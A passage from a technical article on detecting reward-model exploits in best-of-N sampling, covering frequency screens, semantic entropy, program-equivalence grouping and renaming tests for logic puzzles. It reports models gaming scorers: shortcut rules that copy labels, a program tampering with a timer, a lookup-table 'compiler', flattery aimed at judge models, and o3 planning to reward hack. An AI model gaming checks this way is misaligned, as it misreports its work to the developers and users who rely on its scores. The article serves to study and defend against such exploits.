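Values of $m$ in between work like a frequency screen with a soft threshold. An exploit that always ranks first and makes up a share $s$ of the outputs wins $1-(1-s)^m$ of the contests. With 128 outputs and contests of 11, roughly the square root of 128, the exploit wins a majority of the contests once it makes up about 6% of the outputs. It can win with a smaller share if the other answers split the remaining contests. Rakhsha and colleagues found that setting $m$ to the square root of $N$ worked about as well as an automatic procedure that searches for a contest size at which the results are stable.

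Their method improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of five benchmarks, three small language models and two reward models. The largest gain on MATH-500 was for Llama-3.1-8B, from 51.6% to 62.9% with 128 samples. Plain voting reached 60.7%, and a vote weighted by the scores also reached 62.9%, so the contests added little. The contests helped more for Qwen2.5-3B with a different reward model, where the method scored 70.0%, compared with 64.0% for best-of-N, 66.4% for voting and 67.5% for the weighted vote.

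Like voting, the method makes a likely outcome nearly certain, whether or not it is correct. In a sample of 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success on about 175. When a wrong answer wins most often, the method will usually return it, even though a single run of best-of-N might have picked the correct answer by chance.

### Long outputs seldom recur

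Rakhsha and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a final answer, because it has to count how often each answer wins. Two essays or long programs almost never match word for word. If all 1,000 samples are different, each has a share of 0.001, and a threshold of 0.005 removes them all. For these tasks, what passes the screen depends on the rule for deciding which texts count as the same.

Suppose a correct solution has probability 0.02 but comes in ten equally likely forms that a strict rule counts separately. In 1,000 samples, the chance that at least one form appears five or more times is only about 42%. If the rule counted all ten forms together, the solution would almost certainly reach five appearances.

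A grouping rule that is too loose can combine rare exploits into a common one. Suppose there are fifty different exploits, each with probability 0.001. If they are counted separately, the chance that at least one passes is about 17%. If the rule puts them all in one group, perhaps because none contains a final number, the group makes up 5% of the samples and almost always passes.

If the developer groups programs by the values they return, the screen passes a whole group, and the developer still has to choose one program from it. Suppose 400 honest programs and one cheating program return the same values, and the cheating program has tampered with the timer to appear fastest. If the scorer picks the fastest program in the group, it picks the cheating one, as best-of-N would. Picking a program at random reduces the chance of getting the cheating one to 1 in 401 but gives up the search for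 the fastest honest program.

### Relying less on the scorer without counting

A developer can also limit the damage by drawing fewer samples. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates where this decline begins. It replaces each score with its percentile $u$, from 0 to 1, among the reference model's outputs. If outputs at percentile $u$ have an average true quality of $r_t(u)$, best-of-N delivers an expected quality of

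$$f(N)=\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

and HedgeTune looks for the $N$ at which the slope of $f$ is zero. As a simple example, let true quality equal $u$ except in the top 1% of scores, where every output is a worthless exploit. Expected quality then rises from 0.49 with one sample to a peak of 0.81 with nine or ten, and falls to 0.36 with 100.

To find the peak, HedgeTune needs true quality ratings for a calibration sample, for example from a more expensive evaluator. It can also tune a softer form of best-of-N that picks sample $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r(y)}$. As $\lambda$ grows, the choice goes from nearly uniform to nearly the same as best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after altering the scores so that among the top 5%, a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, the best $\lambda$ gave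 roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

#### Capping the increase in an output's probability

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a method that, unlike best-of-N, limits how much an output's probability can grow no matter how many samples the developer draws. They call it pessimistic because it guards against the possibility that a high score is wrong. It aims to return output $y$ with probability

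$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot\max\left(0,\frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\beta}\right)$$

The developer sets $\beta$, and the algorithm estimates the cutoff $c$ from the sampled scores so that the probabilities add up to one. It then goes through the samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to the second factor, and returns the first one it accepts. When scores run from 0 to 1, no output becomes more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as before.

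Suppose an exploit with probability 0.001 scores 1, everything else scores 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The method returns the exploit 0.6% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. But the cap also applies to good outputs. If the output that scores 1 is instead the only correct answer and has probability 0.02, the method returns it 12% of the time. A frequency screen at 0.005 would keep that answer, and the scorer would then choose it almost every time.

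Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, the worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve. That value depends on the scorer's error and the policy's coverage, which the developer usually doesn't know. In their experiments with 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, best-of-N with a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the policy's own, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%. These figures use the best $\beta$ for each task, and many of the differences across their benchmarks were not statistically significant.

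#### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative and instead subtract a penalty from the score of each unfamiliar output. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary responses. The network's error is small for familiar responses and large for unusual ones, so it can serve as the penalty.

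On GSM8K, with 512 samples from Llama-3.2-3B, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. Drawing fewer samples would have achieved part of that gain without the penalty, since best-of-N alone peaked at 79.3%. On the harder BIG-Bench Hard tasks, also with 512 samples, the penalty alone did best, with 22.1% accuracy, compared with 11.0% for the penalty and reward model together and 1.7% for the reward model alone.

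Familiarity depends partly on formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although it ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. The penalty might therefore be small for an exploit in the usual format and large for a correct answer in an unusual one.

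The penalty also depends on the small network being somewhat inaccurate. Larger networks reproduced the features more closely but led to slightly worse selection. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks also reproducing the features of unfamiliar responses.

#### Rewarding similarity to the other samples

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for resembling the other samples. Their rule selects the output that maximizes

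$$\hat r(y)+\beta\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}U(y,y_i)$$

where $U$ is the similarity between two outputs. If $U$ were 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the bonus would be $\beta$ times the answer's share of the samples. The rule thus extends frequency counting to texts that never recur. Jinnai and colleagues measure similarity by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and taking the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

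They also tried a penalty based on the probability the model assigned to each exact text, but in most cases this didn't improve on best-of-N. The penalty treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as unrelated. Its size also ranged from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses to one question about Broadway actors.

The similarity bonus beat best-of-N in most tests on general instructions and on helpfulness and harmlessness data. The tests used a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality, so the results would not have revealed any flaw it shared with the scorer. The best $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the dataset and reward model, though about ten example prompts were enough to choose a good value.

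Yu and colleagues object that comparing every pair of samples takes too much computation as $N$ grows. With cosine similarity, a developer can avoid the pairwise comparisons by scaling every embedding to length one and averaging them. An output's average similarity to the samples is then its dot product with that average, so the computation grows only in proportion to $N$.

A more serious weakness is that an exploit can resemble honest outputs. Changing one line of a long program may completely alter what it does while barely changing its embedding.

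### The cost in rare correct answers

All of these methods favor typical outputs, so they can reject a correct answer because it is unusual. In Di and colleagues' AIME results, with ten answers allowed per problem, best-of-N included the correct one on 22 of the 30 problems, but a threshold of 0.015 reduced this to 18. The screened method solved as many problems with two answers as with ten. Evidently, any correct answer that survived the screen was among the two highest-scoring survivors, so the method failed only when the policy never produced the correct answer or the screen removed it.

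On GSM8K, the same threshold raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.2% with one answer per problem but lowered it from 93.3% to 91.2% with ten. Removing misleading answers helps a developer who can submit only one, but there is less reason to remove any when the developer can submit ten.

A minimum frequency does the most harm on problems where the policy seldom succeeds, the same problems where drawing thousands of samples is most useful. If the scorer is a proof checker that almost never accepts a false proof, the minimum discards rare correct proofs and removes few exploits. With a less reliable scorer, a rare high-scoring answer could be correct or an exploit, and no frequency threshold can separate correct answers from equally rare exploits. Instead of discarding rare high-scoring answers, the developer can have a person or a different evaluator examine them.

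## Semantic entropy for free-form answers

Counting exact matches works for numbers, but sentences seldom match word for word, even when the model consistently gives the same answer. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris", and a program that compares the texts would count three different answers. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary once a researcher has grouped them by meaning.

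Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) with a similar example. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of a distribution, $-\sum p\ln p$, is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. It is 0.94 for the three texts but only 0.33 for the two meanings, which have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

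### Grouping by entailment

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues give two answers the same meaning only if each entails the other. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample $M$ answers to the same prompt, changing only the random seed.
2. Let the first answer start a group. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group, and add it to a group if entailment holds in both directions. If it fits nowhere, it starts a new group.
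3. Work out the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

A small model trained to recognize entailment can compare the answers. Its input includes the question with each answer, because "Paris" on its own is not a complete claim.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give two ways to do the third step. The first uses the probabilities of the tokens. Multiplying them would penalize long answers, so the researchers take the geometric mean, $\tilde p(s)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(s_t\mid s_{<t},x)\right)^{1/T}$, for an answer $s$ of $T$ tokens. They add these values within each group $C_k$ and divide by the total:

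$$P(C_k)=\frac{\sum_{s\in C_k}\tilde p(s)}{\sum_j\sum_{s\in C_j}\tilde p(s)},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=-\sum_k P(C_k)\ln P(C_k)$$

The second needs only the texts. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $M$ answers, its estimated probability is its share:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{count}}=-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{M}\ln\frac{n_k}{M}$$

If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the count-based entropy is $0.306+0.361+0.230=0.90$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The entropy is 0 if all ten fall into one group and $\ln 10=2.30$ if no two agree. The two versions performed about equally well in the 2024 experiments. The estimator printed in the 2023 paper instead gives every group equal weight, and would return 1.20 rather than 0.33 for the Paris example.

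Ten samples can have zero semantic entropy even if the model sometimes gives other answers. If those answers have a combined probability of 5%, all ten samples will still agree about 60% of the time.

### The founding experiments and their scope

Researchers usually judge such measures by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy reached 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. Counting the groups instead gave 0.79 and 0.66.

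Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary mathematics. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy and one at temperature 0.1 to check for correctness. They used GPT-3.5 to determine which answers entailed each other, and GPT-4 to compare the temperature 0.1 answer with a reference answer. They withheld the background passages that come with some of the questions because the models made too few errors when given them.

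Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The classifier did worse on kinds of questions absent from its training data, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighboring one. The researchers explicitly exclude misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. Exploits that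 a model has learned in training are also not confabulations in this sense. Kuhn and colleagues likewise warn that their method does not protect against deception.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, draw a similar boundary. They divide errors into missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by misleading words in the prompt, and unstable inference, and consider uncertainty measures best suited to unstable inference. In one example of distraction, the model must name a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. It picks Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, although Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model links Clapton more strongly with the record label, and a new seed does not change that link.

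### Entropy describes the prompt, not the chosen output

Semantic entropy was built to flag questions that a model cannot answer reliably, but a developer who has let a scorer choose one output needs to assess that particular output. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty, which is a property of the prompt, from confidence, which is a property of a particular response. In the paper's tests on three sets of questions, scores for individual responses were usually better than a single score for the whole prompt at predicting whether a response was correct.

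For an output $y$ and fresh samples $y_1,\dots,y_M$, the relevant figure is the share of samples in the output's own group:

$$c(y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}(y_i\text{ means the same as }y)$$

Entropy can rank two outputs in the wrong order. Suppose that on one prompt, nine of ten answers are correct and agree, and the tenth is an exploit that gets the highest score. The entropy is 0.33. On another prompt, six answers are correct and agree, four are wrong in four different ways, and a correct one gets the highest score. The entropy is 1.23. A developer who accepts the top-scoring answer only when the entropy is below 1 would accept the exploit and reject the correct answer. The share of the ten answers that have the same meaning as the top-scoring one is 0.1 for the exploit and 0.6 for the correct answer, so accepting only answers with a share above 0.3 gets both right.

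The difference is larger for rarer exploits. If the policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 draws and otherwise answers correctly, best-of-1,000 will often return the exploit. Ten fresh samples will almost certainly all be correct, so their semantic entropy will be zero. That looks like the strongest possible assurance, even though the chosen output disagrees with every sample. A frequency screen applied to groups of meaning would reject the output because none of the samples share its meaning.

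The share of answers in the largest group does not necessarily equal the probability that the group's answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) compared the two by drawing 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For base models, which are trained only to predict text, the largest group's share was close to the accuracy of that group's answer when the model answered directly. Among questions where the share was 70%, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time.

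The proposed explanation is that a model predicts text less well whenever its probabilities don't match how often its answers are right. For example, a model that put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time could predict the text better by lowering that probability. It can learn this correction only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

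Many models trained to follow instructions were overconfident. In one family derived from Mistral-7B, a version trained on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated until it was further trained on preferences between responses. Long reasoning also worsened calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. On grade-school mathematics, the most common answer was nearly always right even when it made up a modest share of the samples. A share of 0.7 can therefore correspond to different accuracies in different models. The calibration results also cover only the most common answer, whereas a scorer may choose any sampled answer.

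### Exploits in what the grouping ignores

Suppose ten answers name the same correct medicine, and one of them also praises the user's question and sets every other phrase in bold. A judge model that gives higher scores for flattery and bold type picks that one. All ten answers make the same claim, so the entropy is 0 and the chosen output's share is 1, even though its extra score comes entirely from wording that the grouping discards. Kuhn and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method merges answers that differ only in unimportant tokens, but those tokens may affect the score.

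Padding is a less clear case. If a long answer adds new facts, it entails the short answer, but the short answer doesn't entail it, so strict two-way entailment separates them. If the padding adds no facts, two-way entailment merges them. For some of their tests, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that merges two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. That rule would merge the padded answer with the short one even if the padding contained new claims.

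These exploits do limited damage if the content is correct, since the user still gets a right answer, though with unwanted additions. As with the program that tampered with the timer, returning a random member of the group usually avoids a rare exploit, but if most members flatter the user, a random choice probably will too.

### When the groups are wrong

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 answers labeled by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on the trivia questions and 95.5% on the passage questions. Grouping ten answers that all mean the same thing takes nine comparisons if every one succeeds. If each comparison independently had a 7.3% chance of failing, the procedure would put at least one answer in a separate group about half the time.

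Some mistakes come from disagreement about how much detail matters. One of Farquhar and colleagues' questions asks when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998, so the method put them in separate groups, and the entropy wrongly suggested a confabulation.

Lin and colleagues point out a further problem: sameness of meaning, as a model judges it, need not carry over from one pair to the next. Answer A may match B, and B may match C, while A does not match C. The groups then depend on the order of the answers. Their alternative skips the groups and works with a similarity $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for every pair. The confidence in answer $j$ is its average similarity to all $m$ samples, itself included:

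$$C(y_j)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_{ij}$$

If every similarity is either 0 or 1 and the groups are consistent, this equals the answer's group share. With intermediate values, "Greece" can count as partly agreeing with "Olympia".

The choice of similarity measure matters more than the arithmetic applied to the similarities. Lin and colleagues found that measuring entailment worked better than measuring the absence of contradiction. One model, asked why a plague in ancient Athens was so devastating, gave answers that included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These don't contradict each other, so the contradiction-based score indicated low uncertainty. Junk answers that fool a judge model, such as a lone opening brace, contradict nothing and so would probably also get low uncertainty scores.

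#### Many good answers

High entropy is a false alarm when a question has several good answers. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, as of 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, since the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. In the extreme case of a request for a poem, ten good responses would all differ in meaning, so the entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, and each poem's share would be 0.1. An exploit that appeared once in the ten would have the same share as each legitimate poem.

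Long factual texts have a similar problem, because one biography may begin with a person's family and another with their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore checked each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and they averaged the entropy over the six questions. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The method works for text made of checkable claims, so it would not help with the poems.

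### Adding token-level evidence

If every sample lands in one group, semantic entropy is zero and cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Some variants also use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, go back to the raw scores $z$ that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. Adding 5 to the raw score of every possible token leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities carry no trace of the overall level. Ma and colleagues expect that level to be higher on material the model saw often in training. They group $n$ answers by meaning as before and assign each group an energy, where low energy means high confidence:

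$$E(C_k)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C_k}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}z_{i,t}$$

Here $z_{i,t}$ is the raw score of the token the model wrote at position $t$ of answer $i$. The formula multiplies the group's share by the average raw score within the group, then negates the result. Semantic Energy therefore already measures the output's group and not just the prompt.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, one group only |
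|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, English trivia | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, English trivia | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% |

The figures are AUROC values. Some of the gain in the middle column may come from using the group's share instead of the entropy. The last column isolates the raw scores, because every share there is 1 and semantic entropy therefore has an AUROC of 50%. The raw scores add information, but 59% to 67% is a weak signal. Most commercial interfaces also don't provide the raw scores.

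*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods that use only texts and token probabilities. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven benchmarks, much worse than in the original experiments. The comparison is not exact, because the paper grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings rather than by entailment. Semantic entropy reached 0.62, one of its better scores, on a benchmark of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, so false alarms on such questions don't explain the weak results. A more important cause is that many wrong answers formed a single group.

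Two of the alternatives beat standard semantic entropy on all seven benchmarks without training on labeled examples. TopK, which combines uncertainty about individual tokens with how much the model's confidence varies between samples, scored 0.56 to 0.81. One version of CoCoA scored 0.58 to 0.77. CoCoA multiplies the token-level uncertainty of one answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to the others, so it applies directly to an output that a scorer has chosen. But if an exploit recurs in every sample, its dissimilarity is near zero, so the product is small even when the model was unsure about its tokens. Each benchmark had only 30 to 200 questions, and no method was clearly best on any of them.

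### Grouping programs by what they do

Entailment is a poor way to group programs by what they do. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) found that an entailment model put nearly all the programs for a task in one group, regardless of what the programs did. The resulting entropy predicted correctness barely better than chance in almost every test. When a language model instead judged whether two programs would return the same outputs for all valid inputs, AUROC rose to between 0.83 and 0.86 on Python problems. It was 0.63 to 0.70 on Java and 0.67 to 0.84 on database queries.

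They also computed the share of samples that matched the program under test. This share did about as well as the entropy on Python and Java and somewhat worse on database queries, which seems to count against preferring it. But the program under test was the model's most probable output, not one picked by a scorer. Such an output is usually in the largest group, where low entropy and a high share go together. When a scorer picks a program from a small group, the share is low even if the entropy is low.

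The judging model's mistakes were mostly failures to group equivalent programs together. At least 93% of the programs in a group behaved alike, but the model wrongly separated 10% to 18% of equivalent Python programs and perhaps over 40% of equivalent database queries. These errors raise the entropy and lower the share, so they cause unnecessary rejections more often than false assurance.

Running the programs avoids relying on a judge. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave the same, so *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) uses a practical substitute: two programs belong together if they return identical outputs on a shared list of inputs. If they differ on a fraction $\delta$ of possible inputs, then $m$ random inputs miss the difference with probability

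$$(1-\delta)^m$$

Testing two programs on 100 random inputs misses a difference that affects 5% of inputs 0.6% of the time, but misses one that affects 1 in 10,000 inputs 99% of the time. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) therefore searches deliberately for inputs that reveal differences. It starts with all the programs in one group, repeatedly picks two from the largest group, and has a model write a test meant to make them behave differently. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution, which tracks formulas instead of particular values to cover many inputs at once, up to a set bound.

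Catching exploits requires inputs the scorer did not use. The lookup-table "compiler" would be grouped with genuine compilers on the visible tests, since it passed them, but only with similar lookup tables on new programs.

Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement here. If a task has one right output for each input and two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses this to derive a lower bound on the error rate. Two random programs disagree at most twice as often as one random program errs, so 20% disagreement implies an error rate of at least 10%. In its experiments, some disagreement appeared for more than two thirds of the incorrect programs, and none appeared for the rest.

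*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) points out that strict matching can also separate correct programs that differ only on inputs the task never defined, such as an empty list. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no rule with a distance, roughly the fraction of inputs on which two programs differ, with adjustable penalties for crashes. Programs that differ on one input in 100 then count as almost the same. That is reasonable if the task doesn't define that input, but it also hides an exploit that misbehaves only there.

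*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) used the share directly to decide whether to answer. The researchers drew 100 programs per task from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, ran them on inputs written by GPT-4o, and returned a program only if the largest group was big enough. On a set of competition problems, a single random program was wrong about 65% of the time. With the threshold set to allow 2% errors, the method answered 78 of 212 tasks and declined the rest. The researchers chose the threshold using the same tasks, so errors could be more common on new ones. They also left out seven tasks that accept several different outputs. With those included, the method answered only 68 tasks at the same error limit.

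On a second set of short Python problems, four wrong programs came from groups large enough to pass. In each case, GPT-4o had repeatedly misread the task in the same way. After Ravuri and Amarasinghe added one clarifying sentence to each prompt, the largest group was correct on all four.

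## Changing the wording or the test and checking again

GPT-4o's repeated misreadings show that changing something other than the seed can expose errors that resampling misses. A developer can do this at two points in the process.

The developer can reword the prompt, have the policy answer again and compare the two answers. The developer can also leave a finished output unchanged and score it again under a different but equivalent test, to see whether the score depends on something irrelevant to the task.

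Rewording the prompt exposes an exploit only if the policy stops producing it under the new wording. An altered test can expose an exploit that the policy produces every time, because it needs no new output. Write the score once more as the deserved part $q(y)$ plus the scorer's repeatable error $b(y)$, and ignore the noise. An equivalent test leaves $q(y)$ unchanged but may have a different error $b'(y)$, so

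$$s(y)-s'(y)=b(y)-b'(y)$$

A drop in the score means the two tests make different errors on this output. If the score stays the same, either both tests are right or both make the same error.

### Asking again in other words

A pure rewording adds no information. The sentences that fixed GPT-4o's four programs did add some, so they don't count as pure rewordings.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases each, with several versions of the instructions and five random sampling settings. With ten paraphrases, at least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly under the original wording. For another 2%, the model never answered correctly but admitted uncertainty at least once, and for the remaining 36% it did neither.

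Kim and colleagues call the 36% "confabulations", meaning errors that no rewording corrects. This reverses the meaning given to the word by Farquhar and colleagues, who used it for wrong answers that change with the random seed. The newer sense doesn't require the model to repeat the same wrong answer, so some of these errors would still fail an agreement check.

Reseeding seems to recover far fewer right answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) drew ten samples at various temperatures for each error that models stated confidently. At temperature 0.7, 68% of a Mistral model's samples and 72% of a Qwen model's repeated the same wrong answer, and fewer than 7.1% gave the right one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 62%, because the two studies used different models and questions, and the 62% includes every question for which at least one variation succeeded. But Kim and colleagues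 also found that the sampling settings made little difference to their labels. Llama's text was identical across settings only 34% of the time, while the labels agreed 85% of the time.

A single rewording is still a weak check. On the questions that some rewording could correct, the median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. If each paraphrase independently had a 17% chance of producing the right answer, all ten in a set of ten would miss it 16% of the time. A vote over the ten would often return a wrong answer, because the right one would appear only once or twice. Without an answer key, the developer can tell only that the answers disagree.

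The developer would also need to know how often rewording changes a correct answer. Kim and colleagues sorted only the questions that the model initially got wrong, so their results don't include that rate. If correct answers change nearly as often as wrong ones, a change is hardly evidence of an error.

One change to the instructions had a much larger effect than the paraphrases. When the researchers added a version that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors in the uncorrectable group fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with an admission of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. This instruction goes beyond rewording because it invites a different kind of answer, but it is easy to try.

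*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) reports that slightly disturbing the embeddings of the prompt's tokens detects a model's persistent errors better than paraphrasing does. This method requires access to the model's internals, which developers using a hosted model don't have.

Rewording has a more basic weakness as a check for exploits, because it leaves the flaw in the scorer in place. In METR's tests, o3 usually planned to reward hack even when the prompt asked it not to. Agreement across wordings is also weaker evidence if developers have trained the policy to answer consistently across prompts.

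### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues change the test but keep the prompt the same. Their renaming check for train puzzles is called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. In a very small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model must write a rule for identifying eastbound trains, as a short logic program.

The ordinary checker runs the program on the puzzle's own trains and compares the results with the given directions. It accepts both "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" and "train0 is eastbound", which only repeats a label from the prompt.

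In the renamed puzzle, train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars become c1 and c2, while the colors and directions stay the same. The two puzzles are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different names. The rule about red cars still picks out t1, but the statement about train0 fails because it leaves t1 unclassified. An output that passes the ordinary check and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The method doesn't require reading the program or the model's reasoning, so it works on closed models and also catches a list disguised as a rule.

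Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles across 20 levels of difficulty and took one answer per puzzle. They compared models by whether their developers had used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and assigns the reward. Eight models trained without it, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three from Mistral's Ministral family, produced no shortcuts. The shortcut of listing the eastbound trains only requires copying labels from the prompt, so lack of skill can't explain this result. However, the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

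Verifiable rewards don't always lead to shortcuts. Two OLMo-3 models trained with them produced none, but OLMo-3.1, whose developers continued the same kind of training for longer, produced 13.

GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Its genuine solutions also rose, from about 550 at low effort to about 800 at high, or roughly three more for every added shortcut. Across all the models, 40 shortcuts came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano produced nearly three quarters of these, but GPT-5-mini at high effort shows the same pattern, with only one shortcut in the easier levels.

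Counting shortcuts as solutions would completely change the ranking of the models on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column gives the total of genuine solutions and shortcuts, which is everything the ordinary checker accepts.

| Model | Genuine solutions | Shortcuts | Accepted by the ordinary checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
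| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

Under the ordinary checker, GPT-5-nano would rank first, although it found a genuine rule for only 3% of these puzzles.

Reseeding would probably not have exposed the model's shortcuts. Helff and colleagues took only one answer per puzzle, so they didn't measure how often a shortcut recurs. But a model that lists the eastbound trains on every seed would have an agreement rate of 100%, since the correct list is always the same.

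#### Training with each checker

To test whether the ordinary checker causes the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each. They rewarded one copy using the ordinary checker and the other using the renamed puzzles, and tracked both scores for both copies.

For the copy rewarded by the ordinary checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles leveled off. By the end, the two scores differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy rewarded on renamed puzzles, the difference stayed near zero.

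The runs differed only in the checker, so they are good evidence that a checker with this flaw can teach a model to exploit it. The near-zero difference between the scores in the other run is weaker evidence that the model had stopped taking shortcuts, because the difference reflects only shortcuts that renaming breaks, and the model in that run was never rewarded for those.

Renaming the trains would not catch every shortcut. Suppose a model described each eastbound train in full: "a train is eastbound if it has a short red car with three wheels, or a long blue car with no roof", and so on, with one description per train. This is still a list, but it identifies the trains by their features, which renaming doesn't change, so it would pass both checks. To catch it, the researchers would have to test the rule on new trains that follow the same hidden pattern.

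The results come from a single kind of logic puzzle, and the training experiment used a fairly small model. Renaming is also unusually easy to apply here, because the names are arbitrary by design. In most tasks, nobody has a complete list of the features that shouldn't matter.

### Rewriting what a reward model scores

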